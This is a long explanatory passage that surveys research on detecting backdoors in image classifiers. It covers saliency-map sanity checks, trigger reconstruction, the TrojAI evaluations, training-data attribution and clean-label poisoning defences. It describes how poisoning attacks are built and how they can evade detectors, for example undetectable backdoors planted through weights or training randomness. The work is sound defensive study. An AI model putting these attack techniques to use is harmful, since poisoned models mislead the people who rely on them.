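Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the sanity-check results depended on the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map of a trained network marks the digit, and a random network may respond to the digit too, so similar maps from the two networks needn't mean that the method's maps don't depend on the network.

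Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a correct map marks only part of what is visible. In one, each image paired an object from a first group of classes with one from a second group, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both objects on a random network but only the espresso on the trained one, so it passed the test, which requires a method's maps to differ between the two networks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones. An image of a sign with a sticker is similar, because a map of the backdoor should favour the sticker over the sign.

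In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object to how the test is scored. SSIM, the usual similarity measure, compares two images patch by patch and depends on how their values vary together. Random noise is uncorrelated with other images, so a method that drew random dots would score almost perfectly on the test, which rewards low similarity. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

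They also show that randomising weights from the top layer down preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the unchanged lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on the grass, whatever the weights above, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomising one late layer left the logits strongly correlated with their old values, so the map should stay similar too.

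Binder and colleagues instead tested how well maps predicted the effect of replacing image regions with blurred pixels. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, which is nearly the opposite of the ranking from tests that randomize the model's weights.

The scores that researchers use to evaluate maps often disagree in this way. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability measures from psychological testing and found that the scores could be inconsistent from one image to the next, so rankings based on them can be untrustworthy. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, compared maps across methods and scores and found that existing evaluations rest on unstated assumptions and don't compare maps fairly or meaningfully. They also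 found that the maps give too little information about a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes and the modification of images. The last two matter for a backdoor, where modifying an image changes the class that the network assigns to it.

Researchers still use the random-weight test, but with lower expectations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, uses it only as a complementary diagnostic.

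Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be uninformative for the task. Investigators can best use the test on the suspect picture itself. If a random network's signed map also marks the yellow square, the spot is weak evidence. If it doesn't, the picture alone probably didn't produce the spot, but noise still could have.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

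A properly trained network with no backdoor is a closer comparison than a random network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made this comparison with planted shortcuts. In one set-up, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They also used stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog photographs.

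To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut signal to images that the network had put in other classes and measured the share that moved to the class linked with that signal. This share is in effect an attack success rate. They treated networks above 85% as shortcut models and those below 10% for every signal and class as normal.

They then compared maps using SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" below marks the tag and nothing else. These are the results for integrated gradients:

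| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Both models on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Both models on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On dog photographs, the map resembled the ideal almost as closely when the normal model ignored the tag (SSIM 0.77) as when the shortcut model relied on it (0.79). Plain gradients did even worse, scoring 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the shortcut model. The difference was clearer on hand X-rays. SSIM compares whole maps, so agreement about blank areas may account for some of the similarity. Still, an investigator who saw a bright tag on a dog photograph would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it.

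With blurred backgrounds, none of the attribution methods reliably revealed the shortcut, much as one would expect from the results on spread-out triggers.

The bottom row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this case. The numbers don't fully establish this, because a similarity of 0.35 is low, so the maps did differ. Two normal networks trained separately might differ as much, but the table doesn't include that comparison. More fundamentally, no map can mark a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect them.

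The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about the possible shortcuts and others didn't. Those who saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 whether or not they knew. Those who saw only predictions gave it a median of 4. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the shortcuts and used a method that tests a network's response to a concept the user names. The researchers did not test integrated gradients or occlusion maps on people.

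Adebayo and colleagues still think attribution maps can help confirm a visible signal that someone already suspects. They advise computing the map on images that contain the signal, for the class the signal is linked to. In the stop sign example, that means computing the map for the speed-limit logit on an image that contains the trigger.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Experiments can't rule out that another attribution method would do better. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for every method that is both complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

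The theorem is about predicting what the output does when one pixel value changes within a small range around its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- The pixel value has room to vary in both directions, and the baseline lies outside the small range. A black baseline satisfies this for any reasonably bright pixel.
- The network could be any of a rich family of functions. Whatever it does inside the range, it can do something quite different outside. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

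A model with one pixel shows why the score can fail. Let the pixel's brightness be 0.8 and the baseline 0, and consider brightnesses from 0.7 to 0.9:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output from 0.7 to 0.9 | Integrated gradients score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Stays at 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | Rises from 5 to 15 | 10 |
| C | 10 | Stays at 10 | 0 |

Completeness requires each score to equal the model's output at 0.8 minus its output at 0. Models A and B get the same score, although only B reacts to small changes. Models A and C get different scores, although they behave identically near 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour inside the range.

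It follows that any rule based only on the scores has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the share of networks with the behaviour that the rule is guaranteed to catch, and specificity is its guaranteed rate of clearing networks without it. A rule that always has at least a 90% chance of catching the behaviour must therefore have about a 90% chance or more of a false alarm on some network without it. Guessing at random gives the same trade-off.

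This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten networks for each. They varied sampled pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the maps had predicted which pixels mattered and in which direction. Integrated gradients performed close to chance with both baselines they tried. Plain gradients and LIME did too, and the theorem doesn't cover those methods, so completeness can't be the whole explanation. A single pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier, and predicting its effect is probably harder than finding a sticker of several hundred pixels.

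The theorem is also consistent with what integrated gradients guarantees about removing a trigger. If the baseline is the same image without the sticker, the scores add up to exactly the change in output that the sticker caused, for any network. Removing the sticker returns the pixels to their baseline values, while the theorem concerns changes too small to reach the baseline.

Direct tests on the image remain valid too. Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying enough altered inputs can reveal whether a pixel matters, provided the output can't change arbitrarily fast. The test never raises a false alarm, and with n random alterations of one pixel value its sensitivity is

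1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range, ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and ten watermark pixels already need about 20,000 runs. But this is the price of searching for any change that matters. An investigator who suspects one particular yellow square can cover it and run the classifier once.

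### Training networks for steadier maps

Evidence should also not depend on accidents such as camera noise. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, try to make gradient maps steadier by changing how the network learns. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), they show that moving from image x to a nearby image x' changes the gradient map by at most

max|H''| × ‖w‖² × ‖x' − x‖

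where H'' measures how sharply the function H bends. Smoother functions with smaller weights therefore have steadier maps.

Their starting point is adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly in the way that most increases the loss and trains on the result. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) contains a theoretical reason why this concentrates gradient maps on fewer pixels: it favours classifiers whose gradients have a small total absolute size. Bhusal and colleagues add a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Their results for integrated gradients include:

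| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, concentration of scores (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, map change relative to logit change (lower is better) | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-removal test (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette, concentration of scores | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
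| ImageNette, map change relative to logit change | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |
| ImageNette, pixel-removal test | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Adversarial training also made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the image, and blurring helped further. But it made the maps less stable relative to the logits, and blurring only partly reversed this. In the main results, ordinary training was still slightly better on this measure for both gradient methods on all three datasets, although another table gives a lower figure for one of the six blurred cases. The loss of accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, is large.

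In one study, 65 graduate students rated maps from blurred networks 3.33 out of 5 for giving enough information, compared with 2.08 for maps from ordinarily trained networks. Agreement with "I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 to 3.14. These ratings measure how convincing the maps are, not how accurate they are, and nobody tested the networks for backdoors. As with remove and retrain, the steadier map would describe a different network from the suspect one.

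*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the attribution method instead, leaving the suspect network unchanged. Its ImageNet test searched for small changes to a picture that would alter the map as much as possible without altering the prediction. On average, the new method was about 90 times as stable as the next best. But an investigator needs more than stability, because a map that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable without showing what influenced the prediction.

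### Controls an investigator can run

Each of these controls tests a different innocent explanation for the bright spot on the yellow square:

| Control | What to compare | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Several baselines and fills | Maps made with different reference images and occluders | One choice of colour produced the spot |
| Edge detector | The map and the detector's output on the same picture | The map only traces outlines |
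| Randomised model | Signed maps from the suspect network and from copies with random weights | The picture alone produced the spot |
| Harmless stamp | The yellow square and other marks of equal size in the same place | Any mark there would cause the error |
| Clean twin | Maps and logits with and without the square | Something else in the picture caused the answer |
| Clean model | The same stamp on a network trained on trusted data | Any network for this task would react in the same way |

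Fang and Choromanska showed in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2022) that whoever trains a model can also make its maps misleading. The controls should therefore compare logits as well as maps where possible.

Only the checks against the clean twin and the clean model require something an investigator may not have. The edge-detector and randomised-model checks overlap, since both test whether the image could explain the map without the trained network. Passing both is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than passing the randomised-model check alone.

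Varying the baseline and the fill colour shows which highlighted spots depend on one colour, but a black baseline will always miss a black sticker. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) add in *AIM* that masking can create artificial patches, which can also distort tests that score maps by removing pixels.

Comparing the yellow square with harmless stamps can give the test an error rate. Suppose the investigator makes 19 other squares with different colours and patterns, pastes each of the 20 squares onto the same set of clean stop signs, and records the average rise in the speed-limit logit. If the yellow square were no different from the others, it would have the largest effect only one time in 20. The test should leave out the misread sign, because its misclassification led the investigator to pick the yellow square. A strong reaction to an orange square wouldn't rule out a backdoor, though, because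 a backdoor can also respond to marks that resemble its trigger.

The clean model adds a second comparison. Here are some invented rises in the speed-limit logit:

| Stamp | Suspect network | Clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Blue square | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The yellow square adds 5.3 more than the blue one on the suspect network, but only 0.1 more on the clean network. The difference of 5.2 is the part of the effect specific to both this mark and this network. Covering part of the sign can't explain it, because the blue square covers the same part. A general tendency to associate yellow with speed limits can't easily explain it either, because the clean network would probably have learned that too. Networks trained on the same data still vary with their random starting weights, so it is better to compare the suspect network with several clean networks than with one.

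## What a map of one image cannot show about a backdoor

Most of these controls start from a suspicious image. Someone who has just downloaded a traffic-sign classifier has only ordinary photographs of signs, and maps of those photographs can't mark a yellow square that isn't in them. In the earlier two-input model, 10·min(1, 2t) + o, a clean image has t = 0 and o = 1. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the trigger input t a score of 0 because t is already 0 in the baseline, and occluding it with black also gives 0. But the plain gradient for t is 20, because brightening that input would raise the target logit steeply. The gradient on a clean image can therefore contain evidence of the backdoor, and some methods use this evidence to search for the trigger.

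### Working back to the trigger

Trigger reconstruction runs the stamping formula in reverse. The investigator searches for a mask M and a pattern D that would push the trained network towards a chosen class. Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, give the standard search as minimising

average over x in S of L(f((1 − M)·x + M·D), c) + R(M, D)

Here S is a set of clean images, c is the class under suspicion, L is the loss and R is a penalty that keeps the mark simple. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach, using a penalty on the size of the mask. The investigator repeats the search for every class and looks for one that requires an unusually small mark. On the poisoned sign network, a small yellow square would make other signs register as "speed limit", while making them register as "warning" would probably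 require repainting much of the sign.

The search normally uses many clean images. With only one, it can settle on a faint, noise-like pattern that fools the network on that picture and no other. Sun and Kolter's method, SmoothInv, is designed to avoid this:

1. Pick a class and one clean image.
2. Make 40 copies of the image with different random noise and average the network's outputs.
3. Change the image slightly to raise the averaged probability of the class, keeping the total change below a fixed limit.
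4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 400 times.
5. Add the resulting change to other clean images and count how many of them move to the class.

The noise destroys fragile patterns but usually leaves the trigger working, so the averaged gradients point towards the trigger. Step 5 is a transplant test for a mark generated by the search. On four backdoored networks, the generated marks worked well on other images only when the chosen class was the attacker's target.

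The table compares how often the planted triggers and the reconstructed marks succeeded:

| Planted trigger | Planted trigger itself | Neural Cleanse | Search without noise | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| Coloured square, 30 × 30 pixels | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Nine pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| One pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

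The comparison puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage because it had to work from a single image. SmoothInv also tried eight settings for each starting image and kept the best result. Two of its marks succeeded far more often than the planted triggers, so they can't be exact copies. They still resembled the triggers, and for the two pixel triggers the changes appeared in the top-left corner, where the attacker had placed the pixels.

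Sun and Kolter tested no networks without a backdoor and leave detection to future work. The search also requires the backdoor to work on the chosen picture, which it may not do if the trigger affects only some classes. It takes a lot of computation, since each class needs 400 × 40 = 16,000 noisy copies, and a network with 1,000 classes needs 16 million for a single setting. The result may be hard to recognise, since people in Casper and colleagues' test picked the right trigger from synthesised patterns less than half the time.

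### A map of a class instead of a picture

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, make maps that explain a class rather than a particular image. They start with a black image and subtract it from a batch of 128 sample pictures. They then work out which change to the image would push the whole batch towards the class, make that change, and repeat with new batches for 650 steps. Because the same pattern has to work on many pictures, the details of any one picture tend to average out. After some cleaning, the result shows the shapes that the network associates with the class. The method needs sample pictures, but none of them has to contain the trigger.

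The researchers tried this on three backdoored ImageNet networks, and the maps of the target class contained visible traces of the trigger. In one case, shapes from a Nike logo appeared in the map for "castle". The result is promising, but they tested only three networks with visible triggers and judged the maps by eye. They don't report how often a map from a clean network contains a shape that someone might mistake for a trigger. At about 19 minutes per map, checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes on one graphics card would take about 13 days.

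### What TrojAI found about whole models

The US research programme TrojAI tested detectors on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis involves checking the weights for statistical oddities without running the model on any images. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger reconstruction takes more computation and was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds.

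In the five image-classification rounds with published results for trigger reconstruction, the best team's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect separation. But the teams could tune their detectors on example models, and many detectors overfitted to the details of a round, so an investigator with one unfamiliar network would probably do worse.

Reconstruction also works best when the trigger is small and consistent. It is less effective when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger resembles ordinary image content. One team showed that an attacker can reshape the network's response around triggered images so that gradient-based searches miss the trigger. Even after finding a backdoor, defenders can't be certain they have removed all of it.

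In most of the rounds that Reese and colleagues analysed, between 4% and 14% of clean models looked backdoored to at least half the teams. To see whether clean networks had weaknesses resembling backdoors, the evaluators optimised patches against both clean and backdoored traffic-sign networks. Small patches on the signs sometimes fooled clean networks, but none seems to have succeeded more than 80% of the time, except for patches that reproduced a planted trigger. The planted triggers worked almost every time, though the programme had designed them to be that reliable.

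*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted trigger have natural counterparts in networks trained on clean data. A reconstructed trigger therefore shows that a network has a weakness, but not that somebody poisoned it.

Failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that the network has no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes how a malicious trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one. The trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any input slightly so that the model misclassifies it.

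### Which training images were responsible

Even if the investigator had a triggered image and the map marked the yellow square perfectly, the map wouldn't identify any of the poisoned training images. It might also look the same whether the network had learned the rule from 50 of them or 5,000. The investigator could at least search the training set for a visible square, but a faint pattern spread over the whole picture may not give them anything to search for.

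Training-data attribution ranks the training images by how much they contributed to an answer. The most direct way is to remove some images, retrain the network and see whether the answer changes, but there are far too many possible sets of images to try. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, from April 2026, instead estimates how much less certain the output would be if a set S of training images were missing. It models the output as a bell curve with variance v and scores the set as

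½ · ln(v without S / v with all training images)

If removing S would double the variance, the score is 0.35. To calculate the variance, the method compares images by the gradients of the output with respect to the network's weights:

k(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x')

Two images with the same trigger probably depend on many of the same trigger-detecting weights, so k should be large for them. Removing one then makes the output on the other less certain.

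In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, the researchers poisoned 1% of the training images by stamping them with a 3 × 3 grid specific to their class. They changed each stamped image's label to the next class on the list, so cats with the cat grid were labeled "deer". For each of 100 triggered test images, they then used each method to look for the 50 training images responsible for how the model classified it.

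Recall at 50 is the share of those 50 images that appear among the method's top 50. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct image, so it is 1 if the top image is correct and 0.5 if the first correct one comes second. Both figures are averages over the test images:

| Method | Recall at 50 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
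| Gradient product | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| KronInfluence | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Similarity of network features | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| InfoGain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| InfoLoss | 1.000 | 0.999 |

InfoLoss is the score described above. InfoGain is a version that takes less compute and measures how much certainty the set would provide by itself. KronInfluence, the best of the methods that estimate influence, found about three of the 50 images on average. It often ranked one of them near the top, which could help an investigator find a first example but would not be enough to clean the training set.

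Feature similarity did almost as well as InfoLoss, even though it only compares the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. The network had apparently learned to represent pictures with the same grid in similar ways, which made them easy to find. The result may not carry over to triggers that have a less distinctive effect on the features.

The search was probably also easier than a real one. Choosing 50 of the 50,000 training images at random would find 0.1% of the poisoned images on average, not 1.1%. The higher figure fits a search among 5,000 images, the size of one class. The paper's previous experiment restricted the search to one class, and this one seems to have done the same.

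The backdoor experiment also didn't test whether removing the retrieved images and retraining would stop the trigger from working. At the average recall of 0.974, removal would leave one or two of the 50 poisoned images in the training set, and sometimes very few are enough to create a backdoor.

### When the misread picture contains no trigger

Some poisoning attacks never touch the test image. In a targeted clean-label attack, the attacker wants the network to misread one particular picture, such as a photograph of the stop sign at a certain junction. The attacker makes tiny changes to some training pictures of speed-limit signs and leaves their correct labels in place. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a defence against three versions of this attack:

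- Feature collision changes the training pictures so that the network represents them almost exactly as it represents the stop-sign photograph.
- Bullseye polytope surrounds the photograph's features with those of several poisoned images.
- Gradient matching changes the training pictures so that learning from them moves the weights in the direction that produces the attacker's answer.

In feature collision, the network learns to classify points right next to the stop-sign photograph as "speed limit." This moves the boundary between the two classes, so the photograph ends up on the speed-limit side.

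The effect of a yellow square shows up when one network classifies the same picture with and without the square. This attack leaves the misread photograph unchanged, so there is no separate clean version to compare it with. The comparison is instead between two networks' answers to the same photograph, one trained with the poisoned images and one trained without them. Suppose the speed-limit logit minus the stop logit is −4 in the clean network and +1 in the poisoned one. The attack has then raised that difference by 5.

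A map of the speed-limit logit would still have bright areas, since the scores have to add up to the difference between the logit for the photograph and the logit for the baseline. The bright areas might fall on the octagon, the lettering or a shadow across the sign. An investigator would probably see an ordinary mistake, or might suspect the shadow. Pasting the shadow onto other stop signs should usually not change the network's answers, because the attacker wants the network to behave normally on every other image. Subtracting a clean network's map could show which parts of the photograph now count towards "speed limit", but those parts would still be ordinary scenery.

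Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) point out that the detectors of the time also failed on attacks against particular pictures, because they relied on reconstructing a trigger or on its strong features. The evidence of such attacks is in the training set, but people have trouble seeing it there. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose pixels had changed but whose labels had not.

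SAGE, their defence, starts with a small set of training images that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. A separate network turns every picture into a list of features. Each unchecked image then gets a weighted average of the experts' verdicts, counting poisoned as 1 and clean as 0, with weights

e^(τ · similarity)

where τ controls how strongly the closest matches count. For example, suppose there is one confirmed image of each kind and τ is 10. A new image with a similarity of 0.9 to the poisoned one and 0.5 to the clean one gets a score of 0.98.

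On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every test of these three attacks. It lowered attack success to 5% or less and discarded under 2% of the training data. But someone has to confirm the first few poisoned images. Training-data attribution for the misread photograph might help them choose which training images to inspect, although the CIFAR-10 experiment tested attribution only on images with a visible grid.

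### Planted or learned by accident

Suppose a network classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia whenever a certain hospital's tag is in the corner. An attacker may have added the tags to the training images, or the hospital may print them on its X-rays and treat many pneumonia patients. The map highlights the tag in both cases. If the training files, labels and random choices made during training are identical, the final weights are too, so no test of the network can show how the tags got there.

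*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* found no general way to distinguish triggers from natural features. Its detector relies on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but a hospital tag could be the strongest feature even if no attacker added it.

*EX-RAY* (2021) tries to distinguish injected triggers from natural ones. It starts with a reconstructed trigger that changes the classifier's answer from one class to another, such as from "stop" to "speed limit". It then finds the smallest group of neurons whose outputs, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swap the answers. If the trigger works largely through those neurons, EX-RAY treats it as natural, because it exploits a difference the network already uses to tell the classes apart. According to Reese and colleagues, this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

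How often clean models have such natural triggers depends on the definition. *EX-RAY* reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Reese and colleagues counted only the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified, and found two among 72 in that round's test set. *EX-RAY* examines how a trigger works, not where it came from. If most pneumonia images have the tag, the tag is one of the differences between the classes, regardless of who added it.

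An attack that exploits a shortcut doesn't prove that someone planted the shortcut during training. Reese and colleagues imagine a network that learns from clean aerial photographs to associate soccer fields with schools. An adversary could then disguise a military base as a school by building a soccer field on it, without tampering with the training data.

The way to tell the two apart is to trace the data. For the hospital tag, an investigator could check:

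| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests planting |
|---|---|---|
| Original scans | The tag is already there | The tag appears only in the training copies |
| Patient records | They agree with the labels on tagged images | They contradict many of those labels, mostly in favour of one class |
| Upload history | Tagged images arrived in the hospital's routine deliveries | One contributor or one later edit accounts for most of them |

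Comparing image files with their originals and checking their labels catch different attacks, so both are needed. In the skin-photograph experiment by Nikulins and colleagues, the pen marks were already in the originals, so comparing the files would have found nothing. Checking the labels could have exposed the problem, because most of the marked photographs were mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, so only comparing the files would help. Wrong labels can also come from careless annotators, so it helps to know who changed them and when. Training-data attribution can suggest which files to trace first.

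Even if records show that the training data was clean, a malicious trainer may have added a backdoor by editing the finished weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that a trainer can also hide a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training, so confirming that the trainer followed the agreed procedure isn't enough. The investigator would also need to know where those random numbers came from and who has handled the model file since training.
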